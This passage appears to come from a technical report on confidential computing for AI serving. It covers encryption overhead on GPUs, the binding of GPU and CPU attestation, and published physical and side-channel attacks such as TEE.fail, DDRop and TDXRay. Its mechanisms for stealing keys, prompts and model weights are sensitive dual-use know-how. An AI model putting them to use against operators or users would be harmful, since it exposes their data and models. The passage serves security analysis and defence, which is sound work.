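A well-tuned server loses a few percent of its performance, while standard software can lose more than a third. All these authors work for companies that sell confidential computing products or services, so they have an interest in reporting small losses, but they also published the unfavourable results. Most of Yin and Wang's figures come from single runs, so the large differences are more reliable than the small ones.

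Training slows down more. Asad and Grunseid found that on eight B200 GPUs, confidential mode made each training step 13% longer for a model with 41 billion parameters and 11% longer for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token. They summarise the slowdown as 10% to 13%, but when they trained the 41-billion-parameter model with 8-bit numbers, which usually makes training faster, confidential mode made each step 24% longer.

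### Why transfers cost so much

Confidential mode barely slows the GPU's own calculations, but it can greatly slow the transfer of data to the GPU. On the B300, Yin and Wang measured matrix multiplication at 99.8% of its normal speed, while the rate for copying data from the virtual machine to the GPU fell from 55 to 11 GB per second. For the older H100, *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites earlier work that also identified transfers between processor and GPU as an important source of overhead.

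While a model is answering, its weights and KV cache are already on the GPU, so little data has to cross the link. The trouble is that the processor sends many small messages for every token, and each one has a fixed cost. Asad and Grunseid found that sending a single command to the GPU took 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode, compared with 3.45 normally. They estimate that vLLM sends about 185 commands in each step of generating text:

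185 × 12.25 microseconds ≈ 2.3 milliseconds

This matches their measurements with Qwen3.5-9B and a batch of eight requests. Each step, which produces one token for every request in the batch, took 6.79 milliseconds instead of 4.51. With a larger batch, the GPU does more work in each step while the added 2.3 milliseconds stays about the same, so the delay makes up a smaller share of the step's time.

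Software can also send fewer commands. A CUDA graph records a sequence of GPU operations so that the processor can start them all with one command. In a synthetic test with about 181 operations per step, confidential mode made each step take 2.4 times as long without a graph but only 1.04 times as long with one.

Yin and Wang attribute the slowdown to a different kind of message, small copies to the GPU. In their test of vLLM on a B300, 1,138 of these copies took an average of 1,389 microseconds each, up from 32. The increase accounts for 1.54 of the 1.56 seconds that confidential mode added, and they ruled out the time taken to start GPU operations as an explanation. The two teams used different GPUs and models, so each may be right about its own server. Both found that the delay came from the link rather than the GPU.

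Standard serving software makes this worse because it is designed to do other work while data is being copied, but in confidential mode the program has to wait for each copy to finish. When Yin and Wang turned off the vLLM setting that relies on this overlap, throughput rose by 16%. Asad and Grunseid instead moved the waiting to a separate thread so the main program could continue, which was one of the changes that brought the loss on a single GPU below 1%.

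When a model runs on several GPUs, encrypting NVLink also slows it down. Asad and Grunseid measured 10% to 18% less bandwidth, and short messages between GPUs took about four times as long. Users notice less of a slowdown when replies are longer. On eight B200s, MiniMax-M2.7 lost 14% of its throughput with 256-token replies but about 1% to 4% with 2,048-token replies. The GPUs exchange the most data while they process the prompt, and a longer reply spreads that delay over more tokens.

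The slowdown also grows when an operator moves large amounts of data on and off the GPU. Some servers save the KV cache of an idle conversation in main memory and restore it when the user returns. In Yin and Wang's test, restoring it increased the wait for the first token from 405 to 935 milliseconds. Loading GPT-OSS-120B onto a confidential GPU took 287 seconds with vLLM's default method. Yin and Wang cut this to 8.4 seconds by sending the weights through several encrypted channels at once and preparing those channels in advance.

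### Tying the GPU's evidence to the processor's

The GPU and the processor each sign their own attestation report, and both reports can be genuine even if the two chips are in different machines. Suppose a host gives a virtual machine a GPU with confidential mode turned off, along with a report from a properly configured GPU elsewhere. A key broker that checked this report and the processor's report separately would accept both and release the key. The virtual machine would then send the weights to the unprotected GPU. TEE.fail shows that an attacker can borrow a GPU's attestation in this way.

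To prevent this, the virtual machine has to confirm that the report comes from the GPU at the other end of its encrypted session. The same device identity should therefore authenticate both the session keys and the report. The broker also needs proof that the virtual machine made this check. The processor's evidence can provide it, because the virtual machine's measurement covers the verifier program. The virtual machine can also include the GPU's report in the challenge value from the key-release example:

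c = H(n ‖ public key ‖ GPU report)

The broker receives both reports and recomputes c. A match shows that this virtual machine checked this GPU. With several GPUs, the virtual machine has to check and include a report from each one. In Hopper's eight-GPU mode, NVIDIA also includes the switches in attestation.

NVIDIA's attestation service verifies the GPU's report and the processor's evidence as one bundle before the virtual machine receives any secrets. Checking them together is useful only if the evidence links the two chips, and that link depends on the processor's attestation being sound. The GPU's report covers its own identity, firmware and settings, but not the virtual machine using it. An attacker who can forge the processor's evidence can therefore claim that the virtual machine checked the GPU when it didn't.

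## Attacks by someone with physical access to the server

In October 2025, researchers showed that they could forge a processor's attestation with less than $1,000 of equipment. They did this by recording the encrypted traffic between a processor and its memory while the machine was running, without breaking the cipher that protects main memory.

A thief who removes or cold-boots the memory modules gets only one encrypted copy of the data, which is useless without the key. *Fault Attacks on Encrypted General Purpose Compute Platforms* (2016) calls encryption a perfect mitigation for this case, but shows that an attacker who can alter memory in use can still extract secrets. The researchers imitated AMD's memory encryption in software because the hardware wasn't out yet. They recovered the private key by tampering with the encrypted memory while the program GnuPG was making an RSA signature.

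Wilke (2025), in *Security Analysis of Confidential VMs on Modern Server Architectures*, similarly concludes that memory encryption alone protects today's servers only against an attacker who gets a single snapshot of memory.

The main attacks since 2024 all target memory in use. The attacker typically also controls the host's software, which combines the powers of attackers A and D. Anyone who owns the server can get that control with little difficulty.

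### Three ways to attack memory in use

To observe memory traffic passively, the attacker places a device called a bus interposer between the processor and a memory module. The interposer copies the ciphertext without changing it. If the encryption is deterministic, repeated ciphertext reveals repeated data. The addresses also cross the bus unencrypted, as Lee, Jung and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*. Better encryption of the data would therefore still leave the pattern of accesses visible.

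Address aliasing makes two addresses lead to the same memory cells. If a 32 GB memory module reports that it has 64 GB, the upper 32 GB of addresses have no cells of their own and lead to the same cells as the lower 32 GB. The hypervisor may then be able to reach a protected page through its second address.

A replay attack puts old ciphertext back at its original address. Blocking a new write from reaching memory has the same effect, because the old ciphertext stays in place.

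### BadRAM: a module that reports the wrong size

BadRAM, an attack published in late 2024 by researchers in Leuven, Lübeck and Birmingham, falsifies the record of a memory module's size. A small chip on every module stores this record, and the processor reads it at start-up. According to SecurityWeek, the team falsified it with $10 of off-the-shelf equipment. The attack doesn't need an interposer and isn't limited to one generation of memory.

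The attack targeted AMD's SEV-SNP, which normally lets the hypervisor read a customer's ciphertext but not write to it. Aliasing, which makes two addresses refer to the same memory location, restored the hypervisor's ability to write. Wilke, who took part in the work, reports that the team used aliasing to forge attestation reports. Intel's TDX and server SGX were not vulnerable because trusted code checks for aliases at start-up. *Rogue Memory* reports that AMD responded with firmware that checks the memory module's size record.

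Attacks of this kind don't always require physical access. Help Net Security's *Windows 11’s strongest security defenses can be bypassed without a screwdriver* describes an August 2026 attack in which software alone rewrote the size record on several consumer memory modules. The researchers used it against Windows 11, not a server TEE.

### Battering RAM: aliasing after the check

A check at start-up can't detect an alias that appears later. Battering RAM, from researchers in Leuven and Birmingham, uses an interposer that passes traffic normally at first and then redirects some of it. When KU Leuven announced the attack in September 2025, it said the device cost less than 50 euros.

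All enclaves on server SGX share one encryption key, so if an attacker's enclave reaches a victim's page through an alias, the processor decrypts the page for the attacker. Intel (2025) acknowledged that the researchers could read and write anything in SGX-protected memory, and that such an attack could reach SGX's attestation keys. SEV-SNP gives each virtual machine its own key, but the researchers still used aliasing to bypass AMD's fix for BadRAM and tamper with protected memory.

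The attack worked only on DDR4 memory. It did not affect TDX, which runs on later Intel processors with DDR5.

### WireTap: reading the DDR4 bus

Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue disclosed WireTap on the same day as Battering RAM. The attack only observes the bus, and it targeted SGX on servers with DDR4 memory. The equipment again cost less than $1,000. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 essay by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual, reports that the team extracted an attestation signing key in under 45 minutes.

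With that key, the researchers forged SGX reports that Intel's verification library accepted. They tested the attack on four blockchain networks that rely on SGX. They used a forged report to join the test version of one of them, Secret Network, and received the secret seed that the network gives to trusted members. WireTap did not work on DDR5, and the team did not target TDX or AMD.

### TEE.fail: a dictionary of ciphertexts

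A month later, the same group moved on to DDR5. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, describes attacks on Intel's fifth-generation Xeon and AMD's Zen 5 server processors using a setup built from second-hand parts for less than $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, and some companies that relied on TEEs had dismissed physical attacks as feasible only in expensive laboratories.

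The attack recovers a private signing key without decrypting anything. Intel's attestation uses ECDSA, a common digital signature scheme. For each signature, the signer picks a new secret number k, typically 256 bits long, and multiplies a public point G on an elliptic curve by k. To save time, programs often calculate a table of small multiples of G first, then process k a few bits at a time.

Suppose the program handles 4 bits at a time. Its table has 2⁴ = 16 entries, from 0 × G to 15 × G, and anyone can calculate them. For each 4-bit piece of k, the program looks up the matching entry and copies it to a working area in memory. Encryption hides the entry, but the same entry at the same address always has the same ciphertext. An attacker who knows the ciphertext of each of the 16 entries at that address has a dictionary, and can read k from the bus. The ciphertexts here are invented:

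| Lookup | Ciphertext on the bus | Entry in the dictionary | Bits of k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a73c… | 11 × G | 1011 |
| 2 | 05e9… | 2 × G | 0010 |
| 3 | a73c… | 11 × G | 1011 |
| 4 | c418… | 7 × G | 0111 |

Each lookup reveals 4 bits, so 64 lookups reveal all 256. The private key d then follows from the signature. An ECDSA signature consists of two public numbers, r and s, where

s = k⁻¹(h + r·d) mod n

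Here h is the hash of the signed message and n is a public constant. Once k is known, d is the only unknown left:

d = r⁻¹(s·k − h) mod n

Chuang and colleagues needed to observe only one signature to get Intel's key.

They used similar methods to take a signing key from the cryptographic library OpenSSL inside an AMD confidential virtual machine. OpenSSL's code was written to keep its timing independent of the key, but this doesn't help when the attacker can recognise the values. AMD's ciphertext hiding was on, but it doesn't protect against a device attached to the bus.

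A dictionary works when a block of memory has few possible values. A 16-byte block of model weights typically holds eight numbers, which have far too many possible combinations to list. Someone who wants the weights would do better to steal an attestation key and use it to get the decryption key from the owner's key broker.

### How one stolen key passed NVIDIA's check

Intel's attestation for SGX and TDX is a chain of signatures. Intel issues a certificate for the Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), a key specific to one machine. A trusted enclave on that machine uses the PCK to sign a second key, which signs the attestation reports.

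Chuang and colleagues stole a Provisioning Certification Key (PCK) from a machine that had all of Intel's updates. They could then create a second key outside any enclave, certify it with the PCK, and use it to sign any attestation report on any computer. According to the *Physical integrity* essay, one forged TDX report contained nonsensical measurements and still verified as "UpToDate", Intel's highest trust level.

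The researchers then forged the processor's half of the evidence for a confidential GPU and combined it with a genuine report from a GPU in a different computer. The combination passed NVIDIA's attestation while the work ran with no TEE protection. They demonstrated this on a programming notebook host and a front end for a language model, both built with dstack, a toolkit for running software in TDX.

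Someone using that language model would have seen a valid attestation even though the operator could read every prompt. In the key-release example, the broker would have sent an unprotected machine the key to the model's weights. The attack worked without breaking the GPU's own protections.

As with a diversion attack, the attacker can do the physical work on their own server, then use the forged reports against any customer who accepts all genuine Intel machines.

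### DDRop: making new data disappear

WireTap and TEE.fail only read memory. In 2025, the security company Fortanix warned Intel that an attacker could use an interposer to replay old data. DDRop carried out such an attack in September 2026. De Meulemeester and colleagues built an interposer that discards selected writes to DDR5 memory, so the processor later reads the old data as though it were current.

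The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) lists server SGX as a target too. The attacker needs control of the server's software, brief physical access, and an interposer that costs under $200 to build. The interposer is small and runs at normal memory speed. Earlier DDR5 interposers were easier to notice because they were bulky and needed slower memory traffic.

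On TDX, the team forged attestation reports and put a confidential virtual machine into debug mode, which can expose protected memory. The attack doesn't require a bug in the victim's software, because it uses the normal functions through which a hypervisor moves protected memory. TDX's integrity check doesn't detect a write that never arrives, because the old data and its old MAC are both still in memory and match. In 2025, getting past the MACs seemed to require a much more elaborate device that could record and restore both the data and the MAC.

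### Why Intel and AMD exclude these attacks

Intel responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by saying that its AES-XTS memory encryption is not meant to stop such attacks, as its engineers had written in 2021. It did not plan to list either attack in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Intel took the same position in its *TEE.fail* (2025) announcement, which lists the affected processors as fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons and the Xeon 6. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), AMD also placed Battering RAM outside its threat model and did not promise a fix. It took the same position on TEE.fail.

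The companies' argument has three premises:

1. Confidential servers are in guarded data centres, where strangers can't reach the memory modules.
2. The data centre's operator does the guarding, and customers can rely on it to do so even if they don't trust its hypervisor.
3. Protecting the memory bus fully would cost too much memory and speed on a large server.

If all three are true, it makes sense for the hardware to stop malicious software and for the data centre to stop intruders.

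The first premise is well supported for the largest providers. The *Physical integrity* essay describes armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control at Google's data centres. An outsider would have to get past all of these and fit a device to a running server unnoticed. However, according to the essay, the TEE.fail attack takes about 15 minutes, and an insider is already past most of the barriers. KU Leuven names maintenance staff and large-scale government surveillance as possible routes of attack.

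The second premise is weaker because many customers buy confidential computing to avoid trusting the operator. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". Keysight (2025), which makes electronic test equipment, writes that the threat models have always excluded physical attacks. That isn't true of client SGX, which Intel designed to detect both altered and replayed memory. Intel disclosed the change in protection when it moved SGX to servers, so Schneier's objection applies more to how companies sell these products than to Intel's technical documents.

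There is still a reasonable case for relying on a large provider. Dionna Glaze, a former Google engineer whom the essay quotes, argues that confidential computing is useful mainly for making it too expensive to force a provider to hand over customers' data. A provider that ordered staff to attack its own servers would risk its whole business if any of them disclosed it. This argument depends on the provider's incentives and the laws it operates under, so it doesn't apply to every company that rents out servers. A government with power over Intel might not need an interposer, because Intel keeps a copy of the root key from which it derives a processor's PCK, according to Johnson and colleagues.

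A full tree of counters would be expensive, but cheaper designs may be possible. *SecDDR* (2022) proposes protecting the connection between the processor and the memory module. NVIDIA already does something similar on the link to its GPUs. For main memory, this would probably require new modules as well as new processors, and customers would have to trust the modules.

### When the operator is the attacker

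The vendors' argument fails when the server's owner is the person the customer needs protection from. Blockchain networks are the clearest example, because many let anyone join with their own hardware if it has a valid attestation. Secret Network shared one master key among all its validators, the machines that process its transactions. Chuang and colleagues extracted a private key from one validator's enclave and, without needing to forge an attestation, used it to obtain the master key, which exposed the whole network's data.

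An AI company is exposed to physical attacks when it installs its private model on a customer's own servers and relies on a TEE to stop the customer from copying the weights. The customer owns the building, controls the hypervisor and can spend as long as it likes on an attack. A company that rents GPUs from many small hosts faces a milder version of this risk, since it may know little about who can enter each server room.

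### What follows for Arm CCA

Arm's baseline also does not cover physical attacks on the host, and it permits deterministic encryption without integrity or replay protection. No published experiment has tested a bus attack on a chip with CCA. BadRAM lacked the hardware to test CCA, and Wilke says only that CCA may be vulnerable to aliasing.

The closest experiment on Arm hardware, *DisARMed* (Henes, Bowden and colleagues, August 2026), used memory aliasing to compromise both the Linux kernel and TrustZone, starting from an ordinary application. CCA has page checks that TrustZone lacks, so the result doesn't show that Realms are vulnerable. Arm's specifications do seem to imply three weaknesses, but nobody has demonstrated them.

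**Aliasing could allow replay.** The Granule Protection Check looks up each physical address in the Granule Protection Table. If a Realm's page had a second address that the table listed as Normal, the hypervisor could read the page there. It would get scrambled data, because Normal world has a different encryption context. But if it saved that data and later wrote it back through the same address, the processor would reverse the scrambling and restore the Realm's old ciphertext in memory.

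**A dropped write could expose one Realm to another.** Suppose the hypervisor takes a page away from an attacker's Realm. The RMM deletes the page from that Realm's second-stage table, but an interposer discards the write. If the hypervisor later gives the page to a victim's Realm, the attacker's Realm might still be able to reach it. In the baseline design, both Realms share an encryption context, so the attacker would read the victim's data. With Memory Encryption Contexts, the two Realms can have separate contexts, and the attacker would then read only garbled data.

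**The attestation key could leak.** The RMM signs Realm tokens with the Realm Attestation Key and is expected to keep its data in main memory. A ciphertext dictionary might therefore reveal the key, as one revealed Intel's. Chip designers could reduce the risk by choosing Arm's other option, which has the isolated subsystem sign the tokens.

Arm lets chip designers add integrity and replay protection, so these weaknesses won't apply equally to every CCA machine.

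### Which remedies would work

Each attack exploits a different gap, so no single feature of current servers stops them all.

| Attack | Method | Memory | Cost of equipment | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | Aliasing from start-up | Not tied to one generation | About $10 | A check for aliases at start-up |
| Battering RAM | Aliasing after start-up | DDR4 | About $50 | A MAC on each line makes it much harder |
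| WireTap | Observation | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Encryption that changes with every write |
| TEE.fail | Observation | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Encryption that changes with every write |
| DDRop | Replay by dropping writes | DDR5 | Under $200 | Counters the attacker can't reset |

Non-deterministic encryption would make the ciphertext dictionary useless, because the same table entry would encrypt to different ciphertext each time. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them no microcode update could add it to current processors. They expect bus attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

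Software can imitate the effect for small amounts of data. Press coverage quoted in the comments on Schneier's post describes a layout that pairs every 8 bytes of data with an 8-byte counter, so each 16-byte block changes whenever the program writes to it. This doubles the memory needed, which could be acceptable for a signing key, but a model with 16 GB of weights would take up 32 GB.

Integrity modes are available now. Intel recommends its integrity mode against aliasing attacks like Battering RAM on fifth-generation Xeons and Xeon 6 processors with performance cores. TDX's message authentication code (MAC) is 28 bits long, so a random change has about a 1 in 268 million chance of going undetected. Wilke notes that the MAC is stored in main memory with the data and is secure only if an attacker can't guess repeatedly. Integrity mode does not stop TEE.fail, which changes no data, or DDRop.

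**Proof of location** lets the customer check who has custody of a server, without any change to the hardware. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement lets an operator sign a statement that it controls a particular machine, using an identifier in the machine's attestation. An attacker who stole a key from a server in a workshop could still use it to sign valid reports, but no trusted data centre would have endorsed that server.

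When the essay *Physical integrity* appeared in 2026, Intel had published the specification but not the tools, and AMD had announced no equivalent. Microsoft's Azure already signed evidence that a virtual machine was running in its cloud. Google's attestation for ordinary confidential virtual machines had no such signature, though Google was reportedly working on one. *Physical integrity* points out that anyone could run Google's published firmware at home and get an attestation that looked the same. Another project, Proof of Cloud, sends witnesses to verify where machines are, which is hard to do for every processor.

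**A list of approved processors** is stricter and simpler. The key broker releases secrets only to machines that the customer has identified in advance. This is practical for an AI company that rents a fixed group of servers, but it means the company can't run on whatever machine is available. According to the essay, every blockchain network that published a response to WireTap or TEE.fail either already had controls beyond attestation or added them. Secret Network now admits machines hosted on Azure automatically and requires approval for others.

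Location checks and approved lists both still require the customer to trust whoever guards the machine. Deploying a model with more operators increases the risk to confidentiality, because each operator holds a copy of the weights and an attacker needs physical access to only one copy.

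## Leaks through timing, access patterns and the hypervisor's interfaces

A hostile hypervisor can often learn a confidential virtual machine's secrets without touching the hardware or reading any protected plaintext. It shares a processor with the virtual machine, decides when it runs and supplies much of its input. This gives attacker A, who controls the host's software, four routes:

| Route | What the host does | What the host gains |
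|---|---|---|
| Shared hardware | Measures the virtual machine's effect on caches, power use and other parts of the processor | Which small blocks of memory a program used, and sometimes the data itself |
| Page access patterns | Blocks pages of memory and notes when the program tries to use them | The order in which the program uses its pages |
| Readable ciphertext | Compares encrypted memory at different moments | Whether a value has changed, and sometimes what it is |
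| Hostile inputs | Sends false interrupts, reverts writes or misconfigures the machine | Control over what the program does |

The first three are side channels, in which the host mostly observes. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues point out in *TDXRay* that Intel's threat model for TDX excludes side channels in shared processor hardware, leaving software developers to deal with them.

### Caches and other shared hardware

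A processor keeps recently used memory in its cache, in lines of 64 bytes. Cached data is faster to read than main memory, so timing can reveal which lines a program has used. The contents stay hidden, but which lines the program uses may depend on a secret. For example, a program that looks up a word in a table uses different lines for different words.

On TDX, a hypervisor that tries to read a protected line gets only zeros, but Hornetz and colleagues found that the time this failed read takes still depends on whether the line is in the cache. They tested several versions of the method on an old AES implementation that uses lookup tables, a standard benchmark for cache attacks. The version that used performance counters, which count events inside the processor, recovered part of a key byte in all 1,000 trials.

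Power use can also leak secrets. AMD acknowledges that researchers extracted bytes of an AES key from virtual machines by reading the processor's energy meter. To address this on SEV-SNP, AMD offers an option that restricts the hypervisor's access to the meter.

*SKYFALL* describes an attack on AMD processors that recovers data rather than access patterns. To save time, the processor uses a short hash of an address to guess where in the cache the data is. Two addresses can have the same hash, so the attacker picks one whose hash matches that of the protected data's address. The processor then briefly works with the protected data before it detects the mistake. The attack extracted the state of SEV-SNP virtual machines. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), AMD's microcode fix is dated 12 August, and the company planned to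 give server makers the platform firmware in November.

### Tracing a program page by page

TDX lets the hypervisor temporarily block a page of a virtual machine's memory, which is useful for moving the virtual machine to another server. If a program tries to use a blocked page, the virtual machine stops and the hypervisor learns which page it was. The hypervisor can then unblock that page, keep the others blocked and let the program continue. By repeating this, the hypervisor gets an exact list of the pages the program uses, in order.

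The host can get a finer trace by interrupting the virtual machine after every instruction, which is known as single-stepping. Intel built a defence into TDX that detects rapid interruptions and then lets a random number of instructions run each time. Wilke found that an attacker could avoid detection by lowering the processor's clock speed. Intel fixed this by counting instructions instead of measuring time.

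*TDXploit* then showed that an attacker could predict the random numbers by running a second virtual machine on the same core, which made single-stepping more than 99.99% accurate. But each step takes about 3.7 milliseconds, so a million instructions would take about an hour, and the victim could easily notice the delay. Intel has said it will fix this too.

Page traces can also expose a model's weights. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) recovered weights and biases from neural networks in SGX enclaves by tracing the memory accesses of activation functions, the simple functions a network applies to its intermediate results.

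### Reading prompts during tokenisation

Software converts a prompt into tokens by looking up each piece of text in a table, so which parts of memory it reads depends on the prompt. Hornetz and colleagues combined page blocking with cache measurements to follow these lookups while llama.cpp, a program for running open models, ran inside a TDX virtual machine.

The attacker first had to find where the tokens were stored. To do this, the attacker sent prompts that repeated one token 10 times and then 20 times, and looked for a page whose use doubled. Llama 3.2's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens filled 2,175 pages, and finding one token on each page was enough to locate all the others. This took about six hours, but the layout then stayed the same until the program restarted. Once the tokens were located, the attacker needed to observe each victim's prompt only once.

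The researchers tested the attack on 500 short questions and 500 invented personal profiles:

| Result | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity between recovered and original questions | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Questions recovered perfectly | 287 of 500 | 316 of 500 |
| Profiles with full payment card details recovered | 79.2% | 93.6% |
| Profiles with Social Security number recovered | 90.8% | 99.8% |

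Both models tested had one billion parameters and ran on a single processor core. A larger model wouldn't be safer, because the attack targets the tokeniser. Moving the model to a confidential GPU wouldn't stop the attack either, since tokenisation usually stays on the CPU. The attacker needs the model's vocabulary, which is usually public, but not its weights. A busy server that tokenises several prompts at once might be harder to trace, but the experiments didn't include one.

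In its announcement about *TDXRay* (2026), Intel says developers can prevent this kind of attack in software by following its guidance. AMD's bulletin describes the techniques as known and out of scope for SEV-SNP, and recommends avoiding memory accesses that depend on secrets. Neither company promises a hardware fix, so the tokeniser's developers have to address the problem.

Hornetz and colleagues tested such a fix, an "oblivious" table in which all lookups produce indistinguishable patterns of memory accesses. Lookups were 53 to 369 times slower but still took microseconds per token. At five microseconds per token, the lookups for a 2,000-token prompt would take 10 milliseconds, which most users wouldn't notice. *OTRO* (2026) explores another oblivious design for tokenisers.

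The step after tokenisation has the same weakness. The model looks up a vector for each token, and *I Know What You Said* (2025) shows that these lookups can leak both prompts and replies through the processor's cache. That attack was on models running outside TEEs.

### Models that skip unneeded weights

Some serving software runs faster by skipping parts of the model. For any given token, many of a layer's neurons output zero, so the software doesn't read the weights that would multiply those zeros. The weights it reads therefore depend on the text.

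In *SparSEEty*, Jo, Park and colleagues (2026) used the pattern of active neurons to recover prompts and replies from PowerInfer, a serving program that skips the weights of inactive neurons, running on the CPU in a TDX virtual machine. They located each neuron's weights in memory by watching which disk blocks the virtual machine loaded and which memory it used next. They then blocked access to those memory pages to see whether a neuron was active for each token.

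Each neuron gives one yes-or-no signal, so 15 neurons can produce 2¹⁵ = 32,768 patterns, in principle enough to distinguish the tokens in a 32,000-token vocabulary. But some tokens produce the same pattern, so the attacker runs a copy of the model and tries the most likely next tokens until one matches, much as Luo and colleagues did with stolen KV caches.

By monitoring 100 neurons, Jo and colleagues recovered nearly all the text from five models, each with about seven or eight billion parameters. The monitoring slowed the models by only 3.7% to 7.2%. Monitoring fewer neurons caused more mistakes, such as "19 April 2001" in place of "19 April 1984". The attacker needs the weights of the base model, but the attack still worked when the victim had privately fine-tuned that model.

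An operator can stop the attack by turning off the skipping, but this loses a speedup of up to two times. Running the whole model on a GPU also stops the attack. Splitting the model between the CPU and GPU is less reliable. The attack still recovered the text perfectly from three of the five models when the most active half of the neurons was assumed to be on the GPU.

### Ciphertext that the host can read

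SEV-SNP normally lets the hypervisor read a virtual machine's ciphertext, and repeated ciphertext reveals repeated data. *CipherH* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2023) calls this a ciphertext side channel and presents a tool that finds cryptographic code vulnerable to it.

CipherLeaks, published in 2021, was the first well-known attack of this kind. When a virtual machine pauses, the processor encrypts its registers and saves them at a fixed place in memory. The attackers recovered cryptographic keys on AMD's SEV by comparing the ciphertext from successive pauses. The attacked code was "constant-time", meaning that its running time and memory accesses didn't depend on the key, but this didn't prevent the attack, just as it didn't prevent TEE.fail.

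AMD's later remedy, ciphertext hiding, is available on its Zen 5 server processors, but the operator has to turn it on. TDX has a similar protection.

### HyperTheft: stealing a model through its ciphertext

In *HyperTheft*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues used repeated ciphertext to steal the function of neural networks. Networks often write the same value to the same address twice in a row. For example, the common activation function ReLU turns every negative number into zero, so the program may write zero over zero. The attacker records a 1 each time the ciphertext at an address stays the same and a 0 each time it changes. This pattern depends partly on the model's weights.

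The pattern contains too little information to work out each weight, so the researchers trained a second neural network to turn the pattern into weights for a substitute model that does the same job as the victim model. They trained this network on patterns from models they had built for similar tasks. For example, to attack a model that told apart two handwritten digits, they used models that told apart pairs drawn from the other eight.

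| Victim's task | Victim model | Victim's accuracy | Substitute's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 2 classes | LeNet or ResNet | 94–98% | 84–91% |
| Chest X-rays, 2 classes | LeNet or ResNet | 90–95% | 83–89% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR10), 2 classes | LeNet or ResNet | 90–95% | 77–83% |
| Photographs (ImageNet), 10 classes | ResNet | 90–95% | 68–73% |
| Photographs (ImageNet), 10 classes | Vision Transformer | 90–95% | 78–85% |

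Random guessing would be right 50% of the time with two classes and 10% with ten. Generating 21 sets of substitute weights for the ten-class ResNet and combining their predictions by vote raised accuracy to between 91% and 94%.

The attacker needs to know only what kind of input the victim model takes and whether it classifies inputs or predicts a number. The attacker doesn't need to know the model's structure or send it any queries. One run of the victim is enough for a two-class model, while a ten-class model takes at least ten runs. The substitute model also raises the success rate of membership inference from 50% to between 57% and 66%, compared with 67% to 81% for an attacker with the real weights.

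The method may not work on a large language model. The substitutes are not copies of the original weights, and the tasks had at most ten classes. For the Vision Transformer, the attack recovered only the attention layers. The researchers also simulated most of the ciphertext patterns, because the tool for recording them precisely didn't work with current SEV-SNP firmware. Still, HyperTheft shows that ciphertext can leak a model's function, which is a good reason to turn on ciphertext hiding.

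Yuan and colleagues suggest adding a little random noise to intermediate results before the program writes them to memory, so that values rarely repeat. This might add little overhead, but they didn't test it.

### False interrupts, lost writes and misdirected memory

An interrupt makes the processor pause a program and run other code, for example when a network packet arrives. The hypervisor delivers interrupts to its virtual machines, so it can send false ones. SecurityWeek's *Confidential VMs Hacked via New Ahoi Attacks* describes Heckler, an attack developed at ETH Zurich that uses false interrupts against SEV-SNP and TDX. The code that handles an interrupt can change values the paused program was using, so a well-timed interrupt could make a failed password check appear successful. Linux developers have since patched the guest kernel against Heckler.

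CacheWarp, disclosed in 2023, made AMD processors discard data that a virtual machine had just written to the cache. The program then continued with an older value, much as in the DDRop attack but without a device on the memory bus. AMD released a microcode patch.

In January 2026, *StackWarp*, by Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, showed that the host could alter a virtual machine's stack pointer, the register that tracks where a program keeps its temporary data and return addresses. An attacker could use this to run code inside the virtual machine. The flaw affects AMD processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5. SecurityWeek reports that AMD rated it low severity, although the researchers warned that it could expose keys and passwords.

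Two other attacks from 2026 disable SEV-SNP's access control altogether. When an AMD server starts, a security processor sets up the reverse map table that this control relies on. The processor's requests travel over the chip's internal network, and host software helps configure the routes. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde redirected these requests so that the security processor wrongly treated the setup as complete. The host could then read and change a virtual machine's memory. The attack worked every time, according to Tom's Hardware in *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections*.

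*Mior* achieves the same result by redirecting the security processor's reads and writes from main memory to a device the attacker controls. The setup passes its checks, but the real table is never initialised. The attacker needs control of both the hypervisor and the server's BIOS (its start-up firmware), which a cloud provider has. AMD's fix is dated 12 August, but in November The Hacker News reported that server makers would not get the platform firmware until December.

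### What streamed replies reveal

Chatbots usually send a reply a few words at a time, as the model produces it. TLS encrypts the words, but the host of a confidential virtual machine and anyone else on the network path can still see the size and timing of the packets.

*Spill The Beans* (2025) describes earlier work in which researchers used packet sizes to infer the length of each token, then had a language model reconstruct whole sentences. Other researchers used response times to estimate the number of tokens in a reply, which could reveal the target language of a translation.

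Microsoft researchers tested the simpler goal of identifying a conversation's topic. According to CyberInsider's *Microsoft warns of Whisper Leak side channel on encrypted LLM traffic*, they collected more than 21,000 queries for each of 28 models and trained classifiers to pick out sensitive topics such as money laundering. In a simulation where such conversations were rare, the classifiers for 17 models found 5% to 20% of them with no false alarms. Someone monitoring a large population would miss most of these conversations but could be fairly sure about the ones they flagged.

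Other users can exploit timing too. Many servers store the results of processing one prompt and reuse them when another prompt begins the same way, so the second reply starts sooner. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024) shows that one user can exploit these shared caches to learn about another's prompts. A TEE doesn't prevent this, because the same program inside it serves both users.

### How Arm CCA compares

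CCA prevents software from attacking a Realm through its ciphertext. *RealmEye* (2026) explains that the hardware stops the hypervisor from reading or writing Realm memory, so the hypervisor can't compare ciphertext over time. An attacker would need a device on the memory bus to carry out HyperTheft against CCA.

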